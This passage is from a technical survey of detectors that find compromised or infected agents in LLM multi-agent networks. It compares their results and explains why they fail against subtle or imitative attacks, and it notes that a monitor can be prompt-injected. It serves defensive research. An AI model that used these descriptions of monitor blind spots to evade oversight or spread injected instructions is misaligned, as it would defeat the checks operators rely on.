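The attack success rate (ASR), here the share of agents that misbehave, can hide this kind of damage, because an agent that receives no messages can't pick up a false answer. A detector that flagged every agent would therefore keep the ASR at about the level of the first answers, so a useful detector has to bring it below that level.

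### Results on other models and larger networks

Wang and colleagues trained G-Safeguard on conversations between GPT-4o-mini agents and then used it on four other models without retraining. All five models date from 2024. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in the star layout, for prompt injection on CommonsenseQA and for tool attacks. The "Before" column gives the rate at the first answers, and the other columns give it after three rounds.

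| Model | Questions: before | No defence | G-Safeguard | Tools: before | No defence | G-Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 29.1% | 48.8% | 29.1% | 2.7% | 40.2% | 3.6% |
| GPT-4o | 28.6% | 41.0% | 29.1% | 0.8% | 6.7% | 0.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 31.9% | 55.6% | 34.0% | 49.1% | 70.7% | 49.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 26.0% | 56.9% | 30.3% | 6.7% | 16.7% | 25.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24.7% | 74.4% | 29.1% | 17.9% | 67.9% | 25.0% |

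On the CommonsenseQA questions, G-Safeguard prevented most of the spread with every model, but the ASR still ended higher than it began in at least 17 of the 20 combinations of model and layout. Cutting every link after the first answers would probably have done at least as well. G-Safeguard did better on the mathematics problems of GSM8K, where the ASR ended below its starting level in 15 of 20 combinations, so the agents were apparently still correcting one another's mistakes.

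The defence against tool attacks transferred badly between models. With GPT-4o-mini, it lowered the ASR by 23 to 43 percentage points, depending on the layout. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, it raised the ASR by 3 to 8 points across all four layouts. Wang and colleagues don't explain the increase. The detector was trained on another model's writing, so it may have cut off uncompromised agents that would have steered the others away from the hidden instruction. The result for DeepSeek-V3 in a chain is unclear because the ASR with the defence is 42.7% in one table, the same as without it, but 50.9% in another.

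Wang and colleagues also report that G-Safeguard's accuracy in recognising attackers was mostly above 75% for memory attacks and above 80% for agents with assigned roles in the CAMEL framework. If these figures count every agent, they are less impressive than they look, because in a network with three attackers among eight agents, a detector that never flags anyone would correctly classify 62.5% of the agents.

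The detector also worked in larger networks after training on eight agents:

| Agents | Before | No defence | G-Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0% | 25.9% | 0% |
| 35 | 0% | 26.7% | 3.0% |
| 50 | 0% | 23.0% | 3.5% |
| 65 | 9.6% | 50.8% | 11.5% |
| 80 | 0.3% | 22.8% | 2.2% |

The 65-agent network shows the largest drop, but it is also unusual. Nearly 10% of its agents misbehaved before the first exchange, and the attack spread about twice as far as in the 80-agent network. Something besides size must have differed, so the table doesn't show whether detection gets harder as networks grow. It does show that the method still works with ten times as many agents as in training.

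Newer models may behave differently. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026) tested networks on harmful browser tasks, a different threat from a planted attacker. On its measure of harm, Qwen3-VL scored 37% in a star network and about 20% in a chain, while GPT-5.4 never scored above 3% in any layout. A detector trained on GPT-4o-mini would have to find much rarer failures in a network of GPT-5.4 agents, from messages written in a different style.

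### INFA-Guard and the infected agents

G-Safeguard gives each agent a single probability, so it treats a sound agent that repeats a lie the same as the agent that started it. INFA-Guard, which Zhou and colleagues published in 2026, gives each agent two probabilities, one for being an attacker and one for being infected. To help tell the two apart, it adds information about time to each node's list, which contains the embedding of the latest message, the change since the previous round and the average over all rounds. An infected agent's messages should change abruptly when it becomes infected, while an attacker's should be more consistent.

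Infection has to come from somewhere, so INFA-Guard also looks at an agent's neighbours. During training, it adds this penalty for each agent:

penalty = P_infected × (1 − A)² × (1 − B)²

A is the highest attack probability among the agent's neighbours, and B is their highest infection probability. Suppose the detector gives an agent a 0.7 probability of infection, and B is 0.2. If A is 0.9, the penalty is 0.004. If A is 0.1, the penalty rises to 0.36, and training pushes the detector to change its predictions. This rule is of little use in a complete layout, because every attacker is a neighbour of every other agent.

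INFA-Guard keeps applying the same reasoning while the network runs. When an agent looks infected but has no suspicious neighbour, INFA-Guard clears it if it is more than two links from any detected attacker and its infection probability isn't rising quickly. Otherwise, the system assumes it has missed the source and labels the neighbour it ranks as most suspicious as an attacker or as infected. Zhou and colleagues prove that every infected agent has a path back to an attacker, but the proof assumes that agents never go wrong by themselves. If a faulty agent starts with the right answer and then makes a mistake of its own, INFA-Guard can mislabel a sound neighbour.

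INFA-Guard replaces each attacker, rather than pruning it, with a copy of the agent that has the lowest attack probability, including that agent's role, memory and tools. This keeps all the links in place, but in a team of specialists, a second arithmetic checker is a poor substitute for the agent that searched the web. If a compromised agent had the lowest score, INFA-Guard would also replace every attacker it caught with a copy of that compromised agent.

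INFA-Guard has GPT-4o rewrite infected agents' replies, with instructions to remove misleading content and give the correct answer. The agents themselves ran on other models, mostly GPT-4o-mini, so some of INFA-Guard's benefit may come from having a stronger model answer the question, which G-Safeguard does not do.

Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PropGuard*, later reran both methods while testing their own system. The table compares the two sets of results for GPT-4o-mini agents in random layouts, measured as the share of agents misbehaving after three rounds.

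| Attack | No defence | G-Safeguard | INFA-Guard | Rerun: no defence | Rerun: G-Safeguard | Rerun: INFA-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 59.3% | 31.7% | 23.3% | 44.7% | 27.3% | 28.7% |
| MMLU | 41.0% | 17.5% | 15.0% | 44.3% | 18.7% | 17.7% |
| Tools | 67.5% | 13.1% | 2.1% | 48.3% | 25.3% | 17.7% |
| Memory | 38.3% | 18.0% | 6.1% | 45.7% | 18.3% | 12.3% |

In the rerun, INFA-Guard kept smaller leads against tool and memory attacks but no longer led on CommonsenseQA. Yan and colleagues were promoting a rival method and may have tuned both older ones less carefully, though that would not obviously favour either. Distinguishing infected agents therefore seems to help against some attacks, but its value against persuasive wrong answers is doubtful.

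The evidence that repair works better than pruning is stronger. PropGuard traces an attack back to its source, corrects the faulty message, memory or tool result there, and has the affected agents redo the later steps. When Yan and colleagues replaced this repair with pruning and kept the rest of the system, the attack success rate for tool attacks rose from 7.3% to 10.3%, and the share of tasks in which the network withstood the attack fell from 96.7% to 86.7%. In INFA-Guard, removing the repair step did more harm than removing any other component.

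### Following risk over time

A system can cut selected links instead of every outgoing link of a suspected agent. *TopoSHIELD* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a graph neural network that follows the conversation over time and calculates two measures. It uses "node risk entropy" to find vulnerable agents and "edge attack conductivity" to find links that could carry an attack onward. It then cuts the riskiest links and isolates groups of compromised agents from the rest of the network.

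With GPT-4o, this reduced toxicity by 58%, and the agents still succeeded at more than 90% of their tasks. Toxicity is a different measure from the share of misbehaving agents, so the result can't be compared with G-Safeguard's. The reduction is also relative, so an operator can't tell from it how much toxic text still got through.

It isn't clear how much the timing of messages contributes. *GUARDIAN* (Zhou, Wang and Yang, 2025) also models a conversation as a graph that changes from round to round, and Yan and colleagues included it in the rerun. In random layouts, it did better than G-Safeguard against tool attacks (22.3% of agents misbehaving, compared with 25.3%) but worse on CommonsenseQA (31.0% compared with 27.3%). The two methods differ in other ways, so these small gaps may have nothing to do with timing.

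### SentinelAgent and the paths through a network

*SentinelAgent* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to inspect the graph instead of training a graph neural network. The graph includes tools as well as agents, and each edge is a timestamped message or tool call. SentinelAgent maps all the interactions that the design allows before the agent network starts, then records the ones that occur while the network runs.

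SentinelAgent inspects nodes, edges and whole paths. At each node, IBM's Granite Guardian model checks for attempts to override the agent's rules and for made-up tool calls. On each edge, LlamaFirewall checks for injected instructions. SentinelAgent compares whole paths with a library of attack paths, which a language model proposes and security staff revise. If a path matches, SentinelAgent checks its nodes and edges again with a stricter threshold. If it still finds nothing wrong, it passes the case to a person.

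Checking paths can reveal an attack in which each step looks acceptable. For example, reading a file, summarising it and sending an email are all normal, but together they can leak a secret. The method doesn't need thousands of labelled conversations, but someone has to think of the attack path in advance, or at least approve it.

He, Wu and colleagues tested SentinelAgent on two cases. One was an email assistant with three agents that sort, summarise and answer messages. The other was Magentic-One, a general-purpose agent network from Microsoft, where a request for a summary hid code for stealing data. SentinelAgent detected the attacks in both, but two case studies are too few to estimate a detection rate or a false alarm rate.

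The email case also shows that the path of messages does not always reveal an attack. In one attack, a malicious email made the assistant send a false reply. The email passed from the listener to the classifier, to the responder and out through the sender, as an ordinary email does when the assistant answers it automatically. The system therefore had to rely on the content of the messages and the recipient's address.

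He, Wu and colleagues assume that nobody can compromise SentinelAgent itself. This is a strong assumption because the monitor runs on language models and reads every hostile message in the network, so a prompt injection aimed at it could hide all the others.

### How much the graph adds

All these systems assume that the links between agents help to reveal a compromised one. The obvious test is to give a detector the same messages without the links and measure how much worse it performs. Wang and colleagues didn't run this test on G-Safeguard. Their results show that the whole method works, but the text embeddings could account for most of its success.

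*SAIGuard* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a graph neural network to simulate how a message would affect the agents it could reach. Removing the simulation lowered the F1 score for detecting memory attacks from 98.7% to just under 96%. That was the largest loss from removing any one component, but the rest of the detector still performed nearly as well without it.

The clearest comparison of classifiers with and without the graph comes from a related problem. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) tested both kinds on detecting attacks in records of agents' tool calls. A simple neural network that ignored the graph did nearly as well as the best graph neural network, and decision trees that used only the text embeddings did better than both. Most of the useful signal was therefore in the text. Attacks that spread between agents might leave more evidence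 in the links between them than the attacks in these tool-call sessions did.

PropGuard offers a partial test on such attacks. Its inspector starts from the most suspicious messages and decides which others to examine. In the random layout under tool attacks, Yan and colleagues compared several ways of choosing:

| How the system chose messages to examine | Misbehaving agents |
|---|---|
| At random | 32.7% |
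| Spreading outward along all links | 27.3% |
| Highest suspicion scores, ignoring links | 24.0% |
| A trained model that picks which links to follow | 7.3% |

Following every link did slightly worse than ignoring links, because the search included many uncompromised agents. The large gain came from a model that had learned which links to follow. The table has no equally well-trained model that ignored links, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the links and how much from the training.

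The graph may mainly save effort for a language model that reads logs. *EAIR* (2026) gave an auditing model 100 records of agents at work, some with planted problems. The auditor found the problems whether it had a graph with detailed notes, a graph with only links, or no graph.

The layout of a network still strongly affects how far an attack spreads, but the direction of the effect depends on the task. More links usually helped false answers spread in Wang and colleagues' tests, but *MESA* (2026) found the reverse in a simulated customer service team, where corrupting one link succeeded about 35% of the time in a chain and 10% in a densely linked mesh. Each agent in that team held different facts, so a supervisor with only one source had no way to check it. In a debate, where all agents see the question, the success rate was no higher than 7%. A detector trained on debates may therefore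 wrongly predict how attacks spread in a team of specialists.

In some networks, the detector doesn't have a reliable graph. *MAADBench* (2026), a benchmark that runs G-Safeguard on agent logs, draws a link from one agent to another whenever the second runs after the first. This works for a simple sequence, but it can miss a link between agents that communicate through a shared file, or add one between agents that never exchanged anything.

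### Labelled attacks and late detection

G-Safeguard and INFA-Guard both learn from conversations in which the attackers are labelled. Simulations provide these labels easily, but real incidents rarely do, and G-Safeguard is worse at detecting types of attack that were missing from its training. Zhou and colleagues list their method's need for synthetic data and correct labels as a limitation. Ordinary failures, which a detector could easily confuse with attacks, are missing from the training too. *CatchBench* (2026) points out that the tests of G-Safeguard, GUARDIAN and SentinelAgent all centre on attacks rather than innocent problems, such as an agent working from outdated information.

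Detection also comes late. G-Safeguard has to wait for the end of a round, and agents that work asynchronously have no rounds. INFA-Guard needs at least one full round first. Wang and colleagues accept that some agents will already be compromised by then. This may not matter in a discussion that ends in a vote, since the other agents have time to recover, but it matters a great deal if the agents can act on the world. Shi and colleagues point out that cutting off an agent after it has leaked a password doesn't undo the leak.

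SAIGuard checks each message before delivery. It blocks harmful messages from outside, and if someone has altered a message between two agents, it asks the sender to write it again. In its developers' tests, which covered four kinds of attack, the average attack success rate was 34.6% without a defence, 17.4% with G-Safeguard and 5.4% with SAIGuard. The drawback is that every message has to wait for the check.

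## Finding abnormal agents without examples of attacks

Some detectors learn only from conversations between uncompromised agents, so they don't need labelled attacks. They flag any agent that departs from the patterns they learned.

Ordinary conversations are easy to collect, and a detector trained on them isn't limited to known attacks. But it can only find unusual agents, and some of those will be honest agents that reason differently or make a mistake. The training conversations also have to be free of attacks, or the detector will learn to treat an attacker's behaviour as normal.

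### How BlindGuard scores an agent

Miao and colleagues designed BlindGuard to work without labelled attacks. It turns each agent's latest reply into an embedding, using an existing model called SentenceBERT, and collects three lists of numbers for each agent:

- the agent's own embedding
- a weighted sum of the embeddings of its neighbours in the communication graph
- the average embedding of all agents in the network

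A small neural network merges these into a single list z. The average is the same for every agent in a conversation, so on its own it can't separate one agent from another, but the neural network can compare each agent with it. Colluding agents that are linked mostly to one another may match their neighbours and still differ from the agent network as a whole.

Training requires some abnormal agents, and BlindGuard makes them by distorting the embeddings of sound ones:

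distorted x = x + α × (length of x) × (random direction)

With α at 0.8, the distortion moves an embedding by 80% of its length. BlindGuard measures similarity as the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at a right angle. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, a random direction is almost always nearly at a right angle to x, so the distorted embedding has a similarity of about 1/√(1 + 0.8²) = 0.78 with the original.

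Random noise has no meaning, whereas an attacker argues for a particular wrong answer. Miao and colleagues argue that a real attack also pulls a message away from the subject of the conversation, so a detector that has learned the limits of normal replies should detect it. Performance depends on the amount of noise, α. On CommonsenseQA questions in random layouts, the AUC was 52% with α at 0.03, 73% to 75% with α between 0.3 and 0.8, and 63% with α at 10.

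The training method is called contrastive learning. It takes two agents i and j of the same kind, both sound or both distorted, and calculates:

loss = −log( e^(s_ij/τ) / (e^(s_ij/τ) + sum of e^(s_ik/τ) over agents k of the other kind) )

Here s is the similarity between two agents' lists z, and τ is a constant that controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. Suppose τ is 1, two sound agents have a similarity of 0.9, and the first has a similarity of 0.3 with each of three distorted agents. The loss is 0.97. If training lowers the 0.3 to −0.5, the loss falls to 0.55. Training raises the similarity between agents of the same kind and lowers it between agents of different kinds. Miao and colleagues preferred this to an ordinary classifier, which might learn to recognise only the artificial noise.

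Once the network is running, an agent's anomaly score is minus its average similarity to all N agents, including itself:

score_i = −(s_i1 + s_i2 + … + s_iN) / N

In the eight-agent example, let the similarity be 0.9 within the group of agents 1 to 5, 0.9 within the group of agents 6 to 8, and 0.3 between the groups. The scores are:

sound agent: −(1 + 4 × 0.9 + 3 × 0.3) / 8 = −0.69
compromised agent: −(1 + 2 × 0.9 + 5 × 0.3) / 8 = −0.54

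A higher score means an agent is more suspicious, so BlindGuard flags agents 6, 7 and 8. The sound agents would get the higher scores if the compromised ones outnumbered them.

This calculation treats agent 5 as similar to the sound agents, although it answers D. If its reply had a similarity of 0.3 with everyone else's, agents 1 to 4 would score −0.61, the compromised agents −0.54 and agent 5 −0.39. With a budget of three, BlindGuard would flag agent 5 and only two of the three attackers. Agent 5 is only mistaken, but it would look more abnormal than the attackers because their shared false answer makes them similar to one another.

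### BlindGuard against other detectors

Miao and colleagues compared BlindGuard with G-Safeguard, which learned from labelled attacks, and with three general methods for finding abnormal nodes in graphs. One of these, DOMINANT, compresses a graph, rebuilds it and flags the nodes it rebuilds badly. The other two, PREM and TAM, look for nodes that don't match their neighbours.

The table shows averages over the chain, tree, star and random layouts, with agents running on GPT-4o-mini. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of agents that misbehave after three rounds.

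| Attack | AUC: G-Safeguard | AUC: BlindGuard | AUC: best of the other three | ASR: no defence | ASR: G-Safeguard | ASR: BlindGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection, CommonsenseQA | 99.7% | 78.9% | 52.9% | 41.9% | 19.1% | 24.9% |
| Prompt injection, MMLU | 98.9% | 85.2% | 60.2% | 37.6% | 18.5% | 21.8% |
| Prompt injection, GSM8K | 98.7% | 68.7% | 68.9% | 11.9% | 5.5% | 7.5% |
| Tools | 99.6% | 86.3% | 88.8% | 44.1% | 6.8% | 14.8% |
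| Memory, PoisonRAG | 99.7% | 82.7% | 65.0% | 22.8% | 3.9% | 8.4% |
| Memory, CommonsenseQA | 95.1% | 74.7% | 67.0% | 24.8% | 5.3% | 8.2% |

BlindGuard prevented much of the harm in every row of the table, but it was clearly a weaker detector than G-Safeguard. The paper describes the two as comparable in most cases and mentions an AUC above 80%, which BlindGuard reached in 11 of 24 combinations of attack and layout. BlindGuard had no advantage over the older graph methods on tool attacks or GSM8K.

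These AUCs also appear to come from the three flags rather than from the full ranking of agents. Nearly all of them lie on a scale with steps of 0.44 points, which is the difference that one correct flag makes over 60 networks of eight agents. For a detector that only says yes or no, the AUC is the average of recall and the share of sound agents it leaves alone. If c of the three flags are correct, this gives:

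AUC = (c/3 + 1 − (3 − c)/5) / 2 = 20% + 26.7% × c

An AUC of 80% then means that BlindGuard caught 2.25 of the three attackers on average and cut off 0.75 sound agents.

The strongest argument for BlindGuard comes from a test on an unfamiliar attack. Miao and colleagues trained the detectors for prompt injection on CommonsenseQA, then tested them on memory attacks with the same question set. G-Safeguard's AUC was only 60% to 64%, depending on the layout, although it had reached 94% to 96% when trained on memory attacks. BlindGuard scored 73% to 79%, about the same as before. Its ASR was lower than G-Safeguard's in three layouts and equal in the fourth. However, the test covers only one pair of attacks, and training G-Safeguard on several kinds of attack might narrow the gap.

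### How much the training adds

Miao and colleagues measured the value of the trained neural network by removing it and applying the similarity score directly to the SentenceBERT embeddings. This version does not use information about which agents write to which. The table shows its AUC on CommonsenseQA next to BlindGuard's.

| Layout | Prompt injection: untrained | Prompt injection: BlindGuard | Memory: untrained | Memory: BlindGuard |
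|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 67.6% | 80.0% | 72.9% | 73.8% |
| Tree | 67.6% | 74.7% | 71.4% | 72.9% |
| Star | 66.2% | 85.8% | 71.6% | 76.4% |
| Random | 77.8% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 75.6% |

The paper calls the untrained embeddings consistently inferior, but they had the higher AUC against prompt injection in the random layout. (BlindGuard still had the lower attack success rate there, at 30.0% compared with 33.7%.) For memory attacks, training added less than five points in every layout. Much of BlindGuard's ability to detect memory attacks therefore comes from comparing agents' text and finding whose differs most from the rest.

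Features of an agent's neighbours and of the whole network did matter in another test, on PoisonRAG, a memory attack that plants false documents. Detection became much worse when Miao and colleagues removed both and trained on each agent's own embedding alone.

### Word-level evidence in XG-Guard

A short hostile phrase among harmless sentences can be hard to detect from an embedding of the whole reply. In *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) therefore built XG-Guard, which embeds each token as well as the full reply. It adds information from neighbouring agents to both kinds of embedding, then averages each kind over all agents to get a reply theme and a token theme for the discussion. An agent's sentence score is the distance of its reply from the reply theme, and its token score is the average distance of its tokens from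 the token theme.

XG-Guard compares each agent with the theme of its conversation, so a reply about fractions can be normal in one discussion and odd in another. During training, it compares each agent with the theme of its own conversation and with the theme of another chosen at random, using the mismatched pairs in place of attacks.

Combining the two scores is harder than it looks. An attacker's striking words can dominate the token theme, and then the sound agents appear to be the odd ones. After putting both scores on the same scale, XG-Guard calculates:

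score = sentence score + c × token score

Here c is the covariance of the two scores, which is negative when they tend to rank the agents in opposite orders. Suppose an agent has a sentence score of 1.0 and a token score of −0.8, and c is −0.6. The combined score is 1.48, whereas adding the two scores would give 0.2, and the agent might go undetected.

This correction was essential for detecting tool attacks in the tree layout, where XG-Guard had an AUC of 99.6%. The AUC fell to 90.7% without the token level, and to 48.3%, slightly worse than guessing, with a plain average of the two levels.

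In the tests by Pan and colleagues, XG-Guard's AUC ranged from 87.1% to 99.6%, compared with 56.0% to 94.2% for BlindGuard. XG-Guard fell short of 90% in two settings, although they write that it exceeded 90% in all of them. Better detection did not always reduce the harm. For prompt injection on CommonsenseQA in random layouts, XG-Guard had an AUC of 90.7% and BlindGuard 75.1%, but both left 25.0% of agents misbehaving. For memory attacks on the same questions and layout, however, XG-Guard reduced the attack success rate to 0.7% and BlindGuard to 20.3%.

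XG-Guard can also show which words raised an agent's score. In the published examples, it highlights phrases such as "should be accepted as accurate" and "find the personal details", which a reviewer could check quickly. It sometimes highlights punctuation too, because the embeddings of punctuation marks include information from nearby words.

Pan and colleagues trained XG-Guard with different settings for different attacks and question sets, and they don't explain how they chose those settings. This weakens the claim that it needs no examples of attacks. If they chose the settings by comparing results on attacked conversations, they used information that an operator facing an unknown attack wouldn't have.

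### Rebuilding the conversation with GUARDIAN

GUARDIAN, by Zhou and colleagues, looks for replies that don't fit the course of the discussion. It represents each agent as a separate node in every round, and links one agent's node to another's in the next round if the second agent read the first one's message. An encoder compresses this graph. From the compressed version, one decoder rebuilds the agents' embeddings in the latest round and another rebuilds the links. Agents that the decoders rebuild badly get high anomaly scores.

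After each round, GUARDIAN removes the agent with the highest score, and the discussion ends when the remaining agents agree. GUARDIAN keeps training during the discussion on the rounds so far, excluding the agents it has removed. It therefore needs no separate collection of clean conversations, but an attack can enter its training data before GUARDIAN detects it.

In one example, four agents had to work out how many red marbles were in a bag. GUARDIAN removed a compromised agent, then one that had made an algebra mistake. The other two agreed on the right answer, 8.

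The main tests with a compromised agent put it in a group with three other agents, all four linked to one another. On MATH problems with GPT-3.5-turbo, accuracy was 52.2% with GUARDIAN, 32.3% in a plain debate and 43.6% with DyLAN, a system that selects the most useful agents during the discussion. With GPT-4o, accuracy was 72.1% with GUARDIAN, 45.2% in a plain debate and 70.3% with DyLAN. Zhou and colleagues used 100 questions and ran each test three times, so the 1.8-point lead over DyLAN with GPT-4o could be chance.

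They also tested a version of GUARDIAN that sees only the current round. Against a compromised agent, it was between 0.3 and 3.8 points less accurate than the full version, so the history helped a little. In a test on MATH with no attacker, only the agents' own errors, the full version's accuracy fell from 56.2% with four agents to 45.5% with seven, while the version without history scored 53.2% with seven. The paper nevertheless describes GUARDIAN's performance as consistent across network sizes.

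Between 8% and 31% of the agents that GUARDIAN removed were normal, depending on the task and the type of error. The paper also reports a "detection rate" of 67% to 95%. This is the share of rounds in which GUARDIAN picked an abnormal agent, weighted toward the early rounds, so it doesn't measure how many compromised agents GUARDIAN missed.

### Simulating a message before delivery

GUARDIAN and BlindGuard have to wait until an agent has replied. SAIGuard checks each message before delivery by estimating how it would affect the network. Shi and colleagues represent each agent by an embedding of its role, memory, tools and past messages. They attach the new message's embedding to the recipient and a list of zeros to every other agent. A graph neural network then passes this information along the links between agents. Each layer represents one round of conversation, so the tested version, which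 had two layers, looked two rounds ahead.

A decoder trained on normal conversations tries to reconstruct the resulting state of each agent and of the whole network. A large error in either suggests that the message would push the network into an unfamiliar state. The simulation doesn't run the agents' language models, so it is fast but can only approximate how the agents would react.

Shi and colleagues justify the network-wide check with a small experiment. They attacked one of six agents through a tool and found that no agent's state changed by more than 3%, while the state of the network changed by 52%. This difference may not mean that the attack grew as it spread. If the network's state is an average of the agents' states, it can change by such a large percentage only if those states nearly cancel out, so that the change is divided by a small number.

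Networks with SAIGuard completed 89.8% of tasks correctly across four kinds of attack, compared with 80.1% with XG-Guard, 76.1% with BlindGuard and 63.8% without a defence. Most of SAIGuard's advantage over XG-Guard in attack success rate came from memory poisoning, where the average rate was 3.4% with SAIGuard and 39.0% with XG-Guard. The two were almost equal against prompt injection, at 8.5% and 9.1%.

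The comparison favours SAIGuard in one respect. When it detected an attack on an agent, it replaced the malicious prompt with a harmless one, so the agent could contribute correct answers, whereas the other defences only isolated the agent. Shi and colleagues count a task as correct if at least half of the eight agents are right. If three isolated attackers still count as wrong, at least four of the other five agents must be right, but after SAIGuard's repair any four of the eight are enough. If each of these agents is right 80% of the time, independently of the others, the task counts as correct in 74% of cases with isolation and 99% with repair. Operators can make this repair only if they control the agent's prompt, which is unlikely if the agent belongs to someone else.

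### The detection budget

In its main tests, XG-Guard used the same detection budget as BlindGuard, flagging three agents when there were three attackers. Miao and colleagues adopted the budget because some methods give nearly all agents high scores, so a simple threshold would cut off the entire network. But if the budget doesn't match the number of attackers, some agents will be misclassified even when the ranking is perfect.

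One test on the MMLU questions gave BlindGuard a budget of two flags for three attackers, so at least one attacker always remained. In random layouts, the attack success rate was 34.0%, compared with 26.7% for a budget of three and 41.0% without a defence. The paper reports no results for a budget larger than the number of attackers, which is the more likely mistake if attacks are rare.

They also tried a version of BlindGuard that flags every agent above a fixed anomaly score. The table gives the ASR on CommonsenseQA.

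| Layout | Prompt injection: budget | Prompt injection: threshold | Memory: budget | Memory: threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 23.7% | 22.4% | 7.0% | 7.0% |
| Tree | 24.0% | 24.0% | 7.7% | 6.7% |
| Star | 22.0% | 27.0% | 9.3% | 15.7% |
| Random | 30.0% | 29.3% | 8.7% | 15.0% |

The threshold worked about as well in five of the eight cases and clearly worse in the other three. The paper doesn't say how many sound agents the threshold cut off, so it is hard to know what the results mean for an operator. The threshold of 0.5 is also puzzling, because by the published formula an agent's score can exceed 0.5 only if its average similarity to the others is strongly negative. In the eight-agent example, all the scores are below zero, so the threshold would flag no agents. Miao and colleagues presumably rescaled the scores first, but they don't explain how.

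SAIGuard sets its thresholds from the rebuilding errors it makes on sound conversations:

threshold = median + 3 × 1.4826 × (median distance from the median)

If those errors were 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12, their median would be 10. Their distances from it would be 2, 1, 0, 1 and 2, which have a median of 1, so the threshold would be about 14.4. Replacing the 12 with 100 would leave the threshold unchanged, so one strange conversation in the training data has little effect on it. The multiplier of 3 is a choice, but Shi and colleagues found that detection was stable for values between 2 and 4.

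If the errors followed a bell curve, about 0.13% of sound cases would exceed such a threshold. SAIGuard applies it to each of eight agents and to the whole network, and flags a message if any of the nine errors exceeds it. If the nine tests were independent, about 1.2% of sound messages would be flagged. Extreme errors are often more common in practice than under a bell curve, so an operator would have to measure the true false-alarm rate on new conversations.

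### False alarms when compromised agents are rare

Three compromised agents out of eight is an extreme case. Suppose instead that one agent in 50 is compromised, and that a detector flags 90% of compromised agents and 10% of sound ones. Among 1,000 agents:

- 20 are compromised, and the detector flags 18 of them
- 980 are sound, and the detector flags 98 of them

Only 18 of the 116 flagged agents, or about 16%, are compromised. In general, if p is the share of compromised agents, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate, the share of flags that are correct is:

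p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

To make half of the flags correct in this case, the detector would have to reduce its false positive rate to 1.8%.

Flagging a fixed number of agents in every network does even worse. If one agent in 50 is compromised, independently of the others, a network of eight contains 0.16 compromised agents on average, and about 85% of such networks contain none. A detector that flags three agents in every network can therefore be correct in at most about 5% of its flags, even if its ranking is perfect, and it would cut off more than a third of all sound agents.

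A second detector can reduce false alarms if it makes different mistakes from the first. If it had the same error rates and examined the 116 flagged agents, it would confirm about 16 of the compromised ones and 10 of the sound ones, so 62% of the confirmed flags would be correct. However, requiring both detectors to flag an agent would miss 19% of compromised agents instead of 10%. The improvement would be smaller if both detectors relied on the same embeddings, because they would probably flag many of the same sound agents.

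*MAADBench* compares 25 detectors, including BlindGuard, on mistakes that agents made without any attacker. The best detector trained only on fault-free behaviour, DOMINANT, had an AUC of 70%, while the best one trained on labelled faults had 88%. DOMINANT had done worse than guessing against two of the attacks in the BlindGuard tests, so a detector's success against planted attackers is a poor guide to how well it finds everyday errors. Errors that set off later ones were also slightly harder to find than isolated errors, so a detector may flag an agent that passed on a mistake and overlook the one that made it.

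### What it costs to cut off a sound agent

A false alarm does less harm when other agents can do the same work. Suppose eight uncompromised agents vote on a yes-or-no question, each is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Their majority vote is right 87% of the time, with ties broken by a coin toss. If a detector wrongly removes three of them, the majority vote of the remaining five is right 84% of the time.

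The published tests found similarly small losses. Miao and colleagues ran BlindGuard on CommonsenseQA questions without an attacker, and accuracy stayed at 90.0% in three layouts and fell to 88.3% in the fourth. On a second set of questions, it stayed at 100%. These questions were easy for the agents, so discussion could do little to improve their answers. Zhou and colleagues say that GUARDIAN's wrong removals do little harm because agents duplicate one another's work and because GUARDIAN makes at most one removal per round.

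In a team of specialists, the other agents may be unable to replace one that a detector isolates. If it was the only agent with access to a customer database, the others have to stop or guess. Detectors are also most likely to flag unusual agents. In one case that Miao and colleagues examined, agents had to estimate the chance that a pupil would have to hand in his homework. An honest agent added its own assumption that there was a 50% chance the substitute teacher would collect it. Such a departure can be enough for BlindGuard to flag an agent. Yet an agent that tries another approach could correct a mistake that the rest of the group shares.

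A false alarm can also stop an attack by accident. In the star network described earlier, BlindGuard wrongly cut off the central agent, and this kept the real attacker's answer from spreading.

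## Detecting attacks whose messages look normal

A harmful message can look normal. In *When Agents Go Rogue*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) planted passages to mislead agents on whether hertz measure pitch. The expected answer was yes. According to one passage, the hertz is a unit of frequency, but pitch also depends on context, harmonics and the listener. This is largely true, and an honest expert might write the same, but it pushes the agents toward the wrong answer. A detector that looks for odd text has little to flag.

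### How much room a text detector leaves

Zhang, Zheng and Chen (2026), in *When Embedding-Based Defenses Fail*, prove a simple limit on detectors that score embeddings. Suppose the detector accepts any message with a score of zero or more, every sound message scores at least γ, and moving an embedding by a distance d changes its score by at most L × d. The detector then accepts every message whose distance from a sound one is no more than:

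γ / L

If γ is 1 and L is 2, any message within 0.5 of a sound one gets through, whatever it argues for.

Zhang, Zheng and Chen argue that training on blatant attacks makes this zone wide, because the detector can separate the two groups without drawing a tight boundary around the sound group. That is plausible, but a large γ doesn't prove it, because multiplying every score by ten raises both γ and L tenfold and leaves the zone unchanged. The theorem also doesn't show that the zone contains any harmful messages.

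The measurements suggest that cosine distance (one minus cosine similarity) may not reliably separate subtle attackers from sound agents that disagree about the answer. Blatant attackers' messages were 0.236 away from sound ones on average, while those of disagreeing sound agents were 0.198 apart. When the attackers put a short harmful part into otherwise sound text, their distance fell to 0.156, compared with 0.162 between disagreeing sound agents. A cut-off low enough to catch these attackers would also flag many sound agents for holding a minority view.

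### BlindGuard against imitation and decoys

Miao and colleagues tested whether attackers could hide from BlindGuard, which flags the agents whose replies differ most from the rest. In the first test, the attackers knew the right answer and were told to imitate the reasoning behind it while arguing for a wrong answer. The table compares this attack with the ordinary one on the same CommonsenseQA questions. ASR is the share of agents misbehaving after three rounds.

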